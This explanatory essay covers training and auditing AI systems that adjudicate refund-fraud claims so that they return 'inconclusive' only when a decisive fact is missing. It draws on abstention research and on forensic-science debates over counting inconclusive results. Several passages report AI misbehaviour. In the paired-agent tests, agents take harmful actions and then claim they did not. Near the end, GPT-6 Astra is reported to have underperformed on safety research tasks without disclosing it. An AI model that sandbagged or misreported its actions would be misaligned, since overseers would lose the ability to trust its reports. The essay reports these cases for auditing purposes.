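The rest of the file may still reveal the deleted fact. For example, if the customer asked to exchange the coat for a larger size, that request shows that the coat arrived. A clerk's closing note can also reveal the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that models predicting UK employment tribunal decisions exploited this kind of text. The shop should therefore start from the file as it stood before anyone decided the claim.

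The deletion shouldn't leave a visible mark either, because real files rarely show where something is missing. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports a model that answered on 148 of 150 intact clinical notes and abstained on 297 of 300 altered ones. But some of the altered notes contained a mask in place of the missing phrase, or a notice that something had been left out.

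Another weakness of cases built from public events is that models often answer correctly from memory when the supplied text is insufficient, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes. The developer should also vary which facts are missing, because earlier research cited by Pavlíček and colleagues found that models notice some kinds of missing information more easily than others.

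Someone then has to check that each deletion makes the case undecidable. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, generated 120,000 incomplete problems by mapping the steps of a solution, altering a condition the solution depended on and recording the gap. A language model filtered out the failures. In a comparison with human labels on 556 problems, about 94 percent of those the filter classified as unanswerable were in fact unanswerable. Training on the other 6 percent would penalize a model for answering correctly.

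### Points for a justified inconclusive verdict

The three-way reward gives every inconclusive verdict 0 points, but known gaps allow a developer to reward the justified ones and penalize the needless ones. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, use a scheme that would give the coat claim these points:

| Verdict | Complete file | Delivery record missing | Warehouse record missing |
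|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| No fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A model that always returns inconclusive averages −0.33 points over the three files, and one that always accuses averages 0.67, so always returning inconclusive is no longer an easy way to gain points. But the scheme is too lenient on guessing. Suppose the model puts the chance of a gap at g and would judge a complete file correctly. Deciding earns 1 − g on average, and returning inconclusive earns g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1, so the model scores higher by deciding whenever g is below two-thirds.

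If an accusation on an incomplete file instead loses 19 points, deciding scores 1 − 20g on average, and the model should return inconclusive whenever g is above 1/11. That threshold suits accusations better, but always accusing now averages −5.7 points, so the model could collapse again. The shop should therefore raise the penalty only gradually.

The penalty for needless abstention makes a large difference. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three versions of it:

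| Points for a needless "I don't know" | Withheld, complete questions (%) | Right, complete questions (%) | Withheld, incomplete questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 46.1 | 82.4 |
| −0.5 | 22.8 | 57.1 | 63.9 |
| −1 | 20.4 | 57.2 | 68.1 |

Even with the full penalty, the model withheld a fifth of the answers to complete questions, slightly more than the 18.8 percent before training.

The share of incomplete cases matters too. When Tong and colleagues raised it from 10 to 50 percent, their model's score for handling missing information rose from 28 to 53 out of 100, but its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 92 to 82 percent. They settled on making 30 percent of the cases incomplete.

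### Yin's experiment with mismatched answers

Evidence can also be insufficient when no document is missing. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, gave models analyses whose causal claims had a statistical flaw, such as ignoring the people who hadn't replied to a survey. Yin told the models to act on the analysis and didn't invite them to question the claim. A response was correct if the model refused to treat the claim as supported.

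Yin compared four models. The first was Qwen2.5-14B without further training, and the second was a general reasoning model of the same size. The third was Qwen2.5-14B after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers to 1,063 prompts, followed by reinforcement learning. The fourth had the same training, except that Yin shuffled the example answers so that they no longer matched their prompts.

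| Arm | Correct refusal of unsupported claims (%) | False refusal of sound claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25 | 8.9 |
| General reasoning model | 10 | 28.5 |
| Trained on matching answers | 100 | 1.1 |
| Trained on scrambled answers | 5 | 91.1 |

The third model named the specific flaw in each analysis and refused fewer sound claims than the untrained one, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. The fourth model saw the same example answers, but Yin had scrambled them so that they no longer fitted their cases, and this mismatch made the model refuse almost every sound claim. Yin scrambled only the fine-tuning answers, and 60 steps of reinforcement learning with the correct targets didn't fix the problem.

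Supervised fine-tuning alone also reached 100 percent, which left no room for a measurable gain from reinforcement learning. A developer with good matched cases might therefore start with fine-tuning, which is simpler and avoids the risk of the reward-driven collapse described earlier.

Grading was a serious problem. An automatic grader scored the scrambled control at 56 percent correct, while raters who didn't know which model had written each answer scored it at 5 percent. The refusal rates in the table come from these masked ratings, but the false-refusal rates come from automatic grading. The raters rechecked only 18 of the third model's answers to sound claims, and found no false refusals in one session and a single false refusal in the other. The raters were AI models, and Yin did not record which ones.

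The 100 percent figure covers 40 answers to repeated versions of only eight tasks, and the training prompts came from the same task families. Yin can't rule out overlap between the training and test prompts, so the model may have memorized some answers. The experiment is good evidence that mismatched labels do harm, but weak evidence that a trained model would recognize a new kind of gap.

### Hard positives

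If every complete file in training is tidy, the model may learn to return inconclusive on untidy ones. A hard positive is a sufficient file with irrelevant material added. In the coat case, the shop could add a question about scarf sizes, an old newsletter and another customer's complaint about the courier. The file still contains the signed delivery record, so the correct verdict is still fraud.

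*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) tested this on a system where one agent searches for documents and another answers from them. The answering agent earned a point for a correct answer when the documents were sufficient and for abstaining when they weren't. Abstaining is the easier way to earn a point, because a correct answer requires the agent to both accept the evidence and interpret it correctly.

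Their explanation uses a simple model in which evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the agent answers only when the difficulty is below some threshold. Suppose all the sufficient evidence in training has a difficulty of at most b. Raising the threshold above b would only add answers based on insufficient evidence, so the agent has no reason to do it. The best threshold moves above b if training includes enough cases where the evidence is sufficient but harder than b, and the agent can sometimes answer correctly.

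Without hard positives, average accuracy across seven question sets fell from 47.2 to 44.6 percent, and during training the agent answered fewer of the questions it should have answered. Park and colleagues disabled abstention for the final test, so withheld answers didn't cause the drop in accuracy. The overcautious agent had apparently learned less about answering from messy evidence.

Their added documents were irrelevant or only weakly related. Conflicting accounts are a different problem, because the conflict may be a real gap in the evidence. The shop should also add clutter to files that lack a delivery record, or the model could learn to give a verdict whenever a file is long.

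### Rewards for naming the gap

Since the developer knows which fact is missing, the reward can also depend on whether the model names it. Liang and colleagues gave 0.3 points for withholding an answer to an incomplete question and another 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation matched the recorded gap. The trained model withheld an answer and correctly named the gap on 55.1 percent of incomplete questions, up from 0.6 percent before training.

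Most of this came from the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning. The figure was still 50.2 percent without the extra reward for naming the gap, but only 8.5 percent without the initial examples, although the model withheld an answer almost as often. A team should therefore write examples of usable inconclusive verdicts before refining the reward.

Tong and colleagues score five responses to an incomplete problem. Asking for the missing fact earns 1 point, an answer that depends on the unknown fact earns 0.6, and a plain abstention earns 0.3. An answer based on a stated assumption loses 0.3, and one based on an invented fact loses 1. In the coat case, a good adjudicator would combine the first two responses by requesting the delivery record and explaining what each possible result would mean.

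On the paper's own benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 out of 100 when trained with this reward, compared with 48.7 when training rewarded only "I don't know". The difference is small, and the benchmark ranks responses the same way this reward does.

A question is useful only if the answer helps to settle the case. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing fact when the model asked for it, then rewarded a correct solution. The model earned up to 0.3 points for detecting the gap, halved for each earlier turn it had wasted, and 0.7 points for solving the completed problem. It lost 2 points for a needless request. On school mathematics problems with a fact removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B's detection rate rose from 4.6 to 90.8 percent, and the share it eventually solved rose from 1.8 to 61.6 percent.

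However, the model received the missing sentence just for reporting "insufficient information", so it didn't have to work out what to ask. In a version for fraud claims, a simulated courier should answer only the question the model asks, so that a request for the box's weight doesn't also return the signature.

### When the model notices a gap but answers anyway

Gu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model detected the gap in 45.3 percent of incomplete questions but withheld an answer in only 18.6 percent. They trained it to first indicate whether a question was answerable, and to stop if it wasn't. After training, it detected the gap in 88.7 percent of incomplete questions and withheld an answer in 88.5 percent, but its accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8 to 86.8 percent.

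Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, reduced this problem with a single training example. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the first 16 minutes, but not the initial rate. They ran two copies of a model and instructed only one of them to abstain if the question was unanswerable. They then trained the other copy to match its word probabilities, using ten updates and no labels. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 other questions:

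| Training or prompt | Withheld, incomplete (%) | Right, complete (%) | Withheld, complete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Abstention instruction in the prompt | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7 | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| The payphone question | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| The payphone question with the rate restored | 45.8 | 90.3 | 0.0 |

Compared with the instruction alone, training on the payphone question led the model to withhold about 46 more answers to incomplete questions, but it also gave about 11 fewer right answers to complete ones. Restoring the missing rate removed the benefit, so the gap itself must have caused it. Training on a question about which decision an unspecified policy requires also helped, raising the share of incomplete questions on which the model withheld an answer to 74 percent.

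This method mainly changes what a model does about gaps it already notices. When Qwen3-4B's reasoning had identified the gap, the model still answered 42.7 percent of the time before training and 4.5 percent afterwards. The researchers could detect missing information from its internal state about equally well before and after. Training on one payphone question therefore can't teach a model which facts unemployment law requires. Too many updates can also make a model worse. The smallest model did best after four updates, and by the tenth its overall accuracy had dropped from 80.4 to 73.1 percent.

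### Labels from human adjudicators

Labels taken from past decisions reflect clerks' habits as well as real gaps in the evidence. Suppose one clerk writes to the courier for more evidence on 30 percent of complete claims, as a precaution, and another does so on 5 percent. If the first clerk handled 80 percent of the training files and the second handled the rest, a quarter of the complete claims would be labeled "inconclusive". A model that learned these labels perfectly would repeat those mistakes, and a test based on the same clerks' decisions would show no errors.

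Clerks' habits may also be unfair. If clerks ask for extra proof more often from customers in a particular district, the model can learn to use the address. Clerks hurrying through a backlog do the opposite and decide files they should have investigated.

Using AI raters instead doesn't solve this. Yin's two rating sessions agreed on every unsupported claim in the main test. In another part of the study, they interpreted the scoring rule differently and agreed on only 100 of 150 answers.

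On a better labeling form, clerks name the required fact that is missing and the answer that would change the verdict. If they can't, the label shouldn't be "inconclusive". A second clerk should complete the form independently, and disagreements about what the rule requires should go to the policy's owner. The shop can slip some of its constructed files into each clerk's queue. Because it knows which files are complete, it can measure how often each clerk defers needlessly and correct for this before training.

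Past inquiries can also supply real evidence gaps. If a courier's reply reversed a clerk's first impression, the file as it stood before the reply is a good inconclusive case. If the reply confirmed that impression, the inquiry may still have been necessary, since the clerk couldn't have known what the courier would say.

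## Testing whether inconclusive verdicts follow real gaps

On the Colorado benchmark of unemployment claims, 56 percent of the questions lack a critical fact. A system that returned "inconclusive" at random on 56 percent of them would have the right overall rate without reading any of the files.

Matched pairs, in which one version of a file is complete and the other is missing a necessary fact, expose a system that returns inconclusive at random 56 percent of the time. To get both halves of a pair right, the system must return inconclusive on the incomplete version and decide the complete one correctly. It does this on 0.56 × 0.44, or about 25 percent, of pairs, even if every verdict it gives on a complete file is correct. Changing the rate r at which it returns inconclusive doesn't help, because r(1 − r) is never more than 0.25. A system that always decides, or never does, gets no pairs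 right.

### Removing a fact and giving it back

An audit can go one step beyond the matched pair by supplying the fact that the system asks for. For the coat claim, the auditor would run four versions of a file that the system never saw in training:

| What the system sees | Right response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The complete file | Fraud | It over-hedges or misreads the file |
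| The file without the delivery record | Inconclusive, with a request for the record | It guesses |
| The file without the warehouse record | Fraud | It reacts to any shortened file |
| The delivery record, supplied on request | Fraud | It had some other reason for withholding |

A system that returned inconclusive at random 56 percent of the time would pass all four steps on only about 5 percent of claims.

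The last step tests the stated reason as well as the verdict. If the system asks for the delivery record, receives it, and then asks for the van's location log, the missing record wasn't the reason for its inconclusive verdict. The auditor should also vary the reply. Some replies should show that the driver took the coat back to the depot, so that the right verdict is "no fraud". Others should contain only the weight of the box, so that the right verdict is still inconclusive. A useless reply can make the system less accurate. Claude Opus 5, for example, predicted the outcomes of Chinese lawsuits less well after a dialogue that missed the decisive facts than after no dialogue.

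The auditor also has to leave related material in the file, because a gap is easy to spot when nothing else there concerns the subject. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a fact-checking system on 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The system got 49 right when it could search only a small collection, which held nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it got 14 right, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". A few of those verdicts could be correct, since Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed, but probably too few to explain such a large drop.

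A small audit can't rank similar systems. If a system passes 60 of 100 claims, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

### Paired tasks for agents

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also ran paired tests on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop and refuse or ask, such as a missing detail in the instruction or two sources that disagree. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing from a document approved in 2024, but in the altered version the official registry gives the year as 2025.

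The 17 models carried out 81 percent of the sound tasks on average and stopped on 59 percent of the altered ones. They got both halves right in 46 percent of pairs. The two best models had almost the same paired score but erred in different directions:

| Model | Sound tasks right (%) | Altered tasks right (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |

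An operator who worries mostly about false accusations would prefer the second profile, and one with a long queue might prefer the first. The paired score helps catch systems that don't discriminate at all, but the operator still needs both columns to choose between systems that do.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of change. The models got both halves right in only 28 percent of those pairs, compared with about 51 percent when a detail was missing from the instruction. This matters for interpreting the Colorado results, because that benchmark barely tests conflicting accounts. In 74 percent of the failures on problems that appeared only during tool use, a tool had already returned the warning sign, so the agents often failed for reasons other than not finding the problem.

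Some of the altered tasks test caution about high stakes or broken tools, which are not evidence gaps. A language model wrote the tasks, though three human annotators each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### What the system says and what it does

Liu and colleagues checked both the agent's final message and the log of its actions. In 18 percent of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent took no harmful action but never said that anything was wrong. In 2.6 percent, it took the harmful action and then claimed that it hadn't. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An adjudicator with access to the shop's payment system could refund the €180 and then report that the claim is inconclusive. The auditor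 should check the payment account as well as the verdict.

The wording of a verdict is an even weaker guide to whether information is missing. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one that left out whom or what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34 percent of the incomplete questions. Of their answers to the rest, 52 percent were wrong.

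Nobody had asked the models to state their confidence, so the researchers looked for hedges such as "I think" or "might". Three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for unhedged ones. But in a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one was more hedged only 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent by chance. Wrong answers to incomplete questions also contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones. A shop that sends claims to clerks only when the model hedges, for example by writing "there are some indicators of possible fraud", would miss most of the bad verdicts.

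Free-text replies are also hard to grade. Sadi and colleagues found that their raters had scored many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and had to relabel 247 replies. The raters' high agreement did not reveal the problem because both had made the same mistake on every such reply they both scored. Yin's automatic grader gave a model 56 percent where masked raters gave it 5 percent. Both cases are reasons to read a sample of replies before trusting the scores.

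### Guesses that turn out right

Scoring an incomplete file by what really happened would reward a model for luck or for memory.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports a condition in which judge models received 300 claims without the real evidence, along with passages that annotators had written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a conclusive verdict on 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. The smaller model's verdict matched the reference label in 27 cases, and the larger model's in 17. Some of these verdicts may have come from memory, while for others a passage about a different claim may have happened to be relevant.

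Others were plain misreadings. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A system in which the smaller model both proposed and checked the evidence marked the claim as refuted, quoting an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365.

The larger judge was reluctant to decide claims even when it had the real evidence, so its apparent care in this test had little to do with what was missing. With the real evidence, it decided 146 claims and got 156 labels right, while the smaller judge decided 203 and got 186 right. An auditor who ran only the incomplete files would have picked the larger model for its caution. However, the prompt was developed on the smaller model, and a different one might have suited the larger model better.

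One way to test whether a model is answering from the documents or from memory is to change the names. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people, places and organizations in a question and its documents with invented ones, then asks the model again. If the answer comes from the documents, it should stay the same or, if it is a name, change to the matching invented name. The method makes three such copies and withholds the original answer unless the answers from at least two copies agree with it.

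In one example, the question is what position Gareth Bale played in his final season, and the passage says only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" all five times. On three copies with Bale renamed, it gave that answer once and reported no information twice, so the method withheld the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Twin Worlds on 200 unanswerable questions, which they picked because two existing methods favored answering them. One of these methods samples several answers and checks whether they agree, and the other scores whether the documents are sufficient. Twin Worlds withheld an answer on 71 percent of the questions, compared with 9 and 11 percent for these two. Because of how the questions were picked, the two methods were bound to do badly. The other methods tested played no part in the selection, so they offer a fairer comparison, and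 they withheld an answer on between 18 and 31 percent.

A result on a standard benchmark is more convincing. With GPT-5.1, Twin Worlds and the sufficiency score both withheld about 70 percent of answers on a set of unanswerable questions. On a set of mostly answerable ones, the sufficiency score withheld half and Twin Worlds withheld 0.5 percent.

Renaming would help less with the coat claim because the model has no memory of this customer. It guesses from the two earlier refund claims, which stay in the file when her name changes, so it would answer "fraud" in all three copies and pass the test. Renaming can detect a verdict based on information from outside the file, but not one based on weak evidence inside it. To detect a verdict based on weak evidence, the auditor still has to remove the delivery record.

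### When software overrules the model

An inconclusive verdict may come from fixed rules rather than from the model. Many systems use such rules to replace the model's verdict if something is missing from the output.

This explains 18 of the 33 claims on which Pavlíček and colleagues' system reported that it lacked evidence it actually had. On those 18, the model had given a verdict of some kind, and a rule had overturned it. The model itself had abstained on the other 15.

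The most harmful rule checked claims about what somebody had said. It looked for reporting words and then had the model confirm who made the statement and when. The words "had been declared" triggered it on a claim about the date of Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case, as did "states" on a claim about how Nigeria shares its revenue with its states. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right. On the 100 claims from AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real fact-checks, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

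Another rule detected a real error but couldn't correct it. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions, the model found the sentence that refutes it and correctly explained why, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported the claim, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". The same happened with four other claims.

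A shop might have a rule that blocks any accusation without a quoted signature. If the courier's record is a scanned image, the model may read the signature correctly but have no text to quote. The rule would change the verdict to "inconclusive", and the clerk would write to the courier for a record already in the file. The system should log the model's verdict before and after each rule, so an auditor can see whether the model or a rule produced the "inconclusive" verdict.

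The 15 abstentions by the model itself are harder to judge. In several, the model required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, when a passage called a film science fiction, the model did not conclude that the film wasn't horror. This may be over-hedging or a stricter standard of proof. The operator has to decide how much inference the rule allows before anyone can score such cases.

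### How to count an inconclusive verdict

Suppose the shop's system handles 1,000 claims. It decides 700, of which 14 are wrong, and returns inconclusive on 300. An audit finds that 200 of those 300 had complete files. The error rate depends on how one counts the inconclusive verdicts:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 14 / 700 | 2% |
| Count them all as correct | 14 / 1,000 | 1.4% |
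| Count the 200 decidable ones as errors | 214 / 1,000 | 21.4% |
| Count them all as errors | 314 / 1,000 | 31.4% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.4 percent, and a critic could truthfully cite the 31.4.

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count inconclusive results. A firearms examiner who compares two cartridge cases can report an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns did), or an inconclusive result. The counting rule matters in court because the US Supreme Court has told judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate before they admit it, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains. Jurors may not probe the evidence themselves. The journalist David Epstein (2020) sat on a Brooklyn jury in 2009 that heard an expert link shell casings to a gun from the defendants' car. The jury convicted,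 and nobody asked about that testimony during deliberations.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive result is an error if the marks on the cartridge case are good enough for an answer. If a study doesn't count these errors, they said, examiners can skip the hard comparisons and still get a low error rate. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in the study, should decide which comparisons are truly inconclusive.

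The other side replies that an inconclusive result makes no claim about the gun, so it can't be false. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) had already used decision theory to defend such results against the charge that they give the recipient no useful direction. The cost rule supports this defense, since at a 70 percent chance of fraud "inconclusive" has the lowest expected loss. In a later article, Biedermann and a co-author objected that Dror and Scurich confuse what is true with what anyone can know. Whether one gun fired both cartridges is a matter of fact, but whether the marks were "good enough" is an opinion, and a panel can only show how many experts share it.

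Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, reanalyzed firearms studies and found that examiners in some regions returned inconclusive much more often when the cartridges came from different guns than when they came from the same one. According to a summary by CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics, nearly all of those different-gun comparisons should have been eliminations. An innocent suspect therefore often gets an inconclusive result when he should have been cleared, and the false-identification rate doesn't reflect this. Hofmann and colleagues proposed treating inconclusive results like eliminations and calculating separate error rates for the examiner and for the process as a whole.

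The way inconclusive results are counted doesn't always change the error rate much. In a study of handwriting, examiners wrongly matched 114 of 3,713 pairs by different writers, or 3.1 percent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the 3,713 included inconclusive results, and that leaving them out gives 3.6 percent. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that inconclusive results are neither errors nor correct, and that they had already reported the 3.6 percent figure among many others. The two rates are close because only 15 percent of the results were inconclusive. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a firearms proficiency test in which almost half were. An official report on that test warned laboratories not to accept every inconclusive result without question,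 but gave no criteria for telling when one is wrong.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, offer the best way out, which is to stop looking for one number. They compare a method that returns inconclusive every time with one that is always right. Both have a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate of zero, although the first is useless. They recommend publishing the full table of results, with a row for each true state and a column for each possible answer. An auditor who has built the test files can add a row that forensic scientists lack, for files that nobody could decide:

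| | "Fraud" | "No fraud" | "Inconclusive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file, customer committed fraud | 170 | 5 | 125 | 300 |
| Complete file, customer is honest | 3 | 472 | 75 | 550 |
| Decisive fact missing | 20 | 30 | 100 | 150 |

The table covers the same 1,000 claims and shows that the system decided 50 of them with a decisive fact missing. Six of those guesses were wrong and are among the 14 errors, but the other 44 happened to be right, so the earlier table's error rates don't count them. If every response that the file doesn't justify counts as a failure, the system failed on 8 + 200 + 50 = 258 claims, or 25.8 percent.

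The table also shows that, among complete files, the system returned inconclusive on 42 percent of the frauds but only 14 percent of the honest claims. In this system, "inconclusive" works as a weaker verdict of "fraud". A clerk who notices the pattern will treat inconclusive verdicts as a sign of fraud, which will hurt honest customers whose records are missing.

Dror and Scurich's rule requires an independent way to know which cases were decidable. An auditor who builds the test files has one, because she knows whether she removed the delivery record, so the dispute seems less deep for those files. She has no such check on live claims, where it is safer to report all the verdicts separately, as Swofford and colleagues recommend, than to treat a panel's majority verdict as the truth.

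Swofford and colleagues also distinguish performance, which is how well a method's answers separate the true states, from conformance, which is whether the examiner followed the method. An adjudicator that accuses every customer with six earlier refund claims may perform well, because 97 percent of them committed fraud, but it doesn't conform if the shop's rule requires evidence of delivery.

Repeated runs help show whether an inconclusive verdict comes from the file or from the system. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) separates the variation in inconclusive results due to the items from the variation due to the examiners. An auditor can do something similar by running each file ten times. If all ten runs return inconclusive, the file probably has a gap or is consistently hard to judge. If five do, the verdict depends partly on chance.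 When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge model the same 293 requests a second time, it changed its verdict on 20.

### Risk–coverage curves

A system that reports its confidence can be strict or lenient, so a single error rate describes it only at one setting. A risk–coverage curve shows all the settings. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define selective risk as the average loss on the cases that the system decides, which is simply the error rate if every error counts the same. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence is any good, lowers the risk as well. For the shop's 1,000 claims, the curve might run through these points:

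| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 110 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 43 | 5.1% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 14 | 2% |
| 0.97 | 45% | 5 | 1.1% |

If the system withheld verdicts at random, the curve would be flat. At 70 percent coverage, the system would still be wrong 11 percent of the time, making 77 errors instead of 14. The curve also makes it possible to compare systems at the same coverage. A rival with a 3 percent error rate at 90 percent coverage may well make fewer errors than this system when both decide the same share of claims, even though this system's error rate is 2 percent at 70 percent coverage.

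Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on two sets of scientific claims and questions. The models differed only modestly in accuracy, but withholding low-confidence answers cut the error rate substantially. The researchers assume that abstaining carries no penalty, which makes a setting that withholds many answers look better than it would to a customer waiting for €180.

A steep curve doesn't show that the system recognizes gaps. For example, the paper's own method breaks a question into conditions and checks each one against the evidence. For biomedical questions, it answers "yes" if the evidence supports one critical condition and contradicts none, even if there is no evidence on another. Its confidence comes from whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence. In the coat case, a system using this method could confirm that the customer ordered the coat, find nothing about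 delivery, and return "fraud" with high confidence.

The auditor should draw one curve for complete files and plot coverage separately for files with a decisive gap. Coverage for the second group should be close to zero at every threshold the shop might use.

### Unequal rates between groups

Suppose the system returns inconclusive on half of the claims from the north of a city and about a quarter of those from the south. The audit finds:

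| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Complete files | 100 | 160 |
| Inconclusive on complete files | 10 | 16 |
| Files with a decisive gap | 100 | 40 |
| Inconclusive on files with a gap | 90 | 36 |
| Overall inconclusive rate | 50% | 26% |

In both districts, the system returns inconclusive on 10 percent of complete files and 90 percent of files with gaps. Its overall inconclusive rate is higher in the north because the courier keeps worse records there. The model isn't at fault, but northern customers still wait for their money about twice as often. The shop chose the courier, and it could demand better records or pay small northern claims without them. If the system had instead returned inconclusive on 30 of the 100 complete northern files, the shop would have to fix the system.

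Treating complete files equally can still be unfair if the rule asks for facts that some people can't easily supply. For example, a rule that requires a signature at the door will produce more gaps in files from buildings where a porter takes the parcels. Comparing verdicts won't reveal this unfairness, because those files really are incomplete under the rule.

To test the system itself, the auditor can adapt the method in Twin Worlds. The auditor copies a complete file and changes only the customer's name and address, using names that suggest different ethnic groups. Any consistent difference in the verdicts then comes from the name or address.

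### Inconclusive as a cover

An institution may also want some inconclusive verdicts to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warned in 2025 that an institution could hide discrimination behind a model's apparent uncertainty. A lender that doesn't want customers from one neighborhood could have its model report low confidence in their applications. Those applicants would be asked for more documents instead of getting a refusal they could appeal. The lender's error rate would still look excellent because it had decided so few of the cases.

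Two checks can uncover this. The auditor can have the model decide complete files from each neighborhood and compare its accuracy with its stated confidence. If it is right 95 percent of the time on one neighborhood's files but reports 60 percent confidence, that gap needs an explanation. She can also follow real applicants after an inconclusive verdict. Most people who supply what the lender asked for should then get a decision. If applicants from one neighborhood mostly get another request instead, missing documents were not the real reason for their inconclusive verdicts.

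A model can also hold back when its operator hasn't told it to. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

Both checks fail if the lender knows which files belong to the audit, because it can handle only those properly. An outside auditor should choose the files, submit them through the ordinary application form over several weeks, and keep each one open until the lender approves it, refuses it or misses its own deadline.
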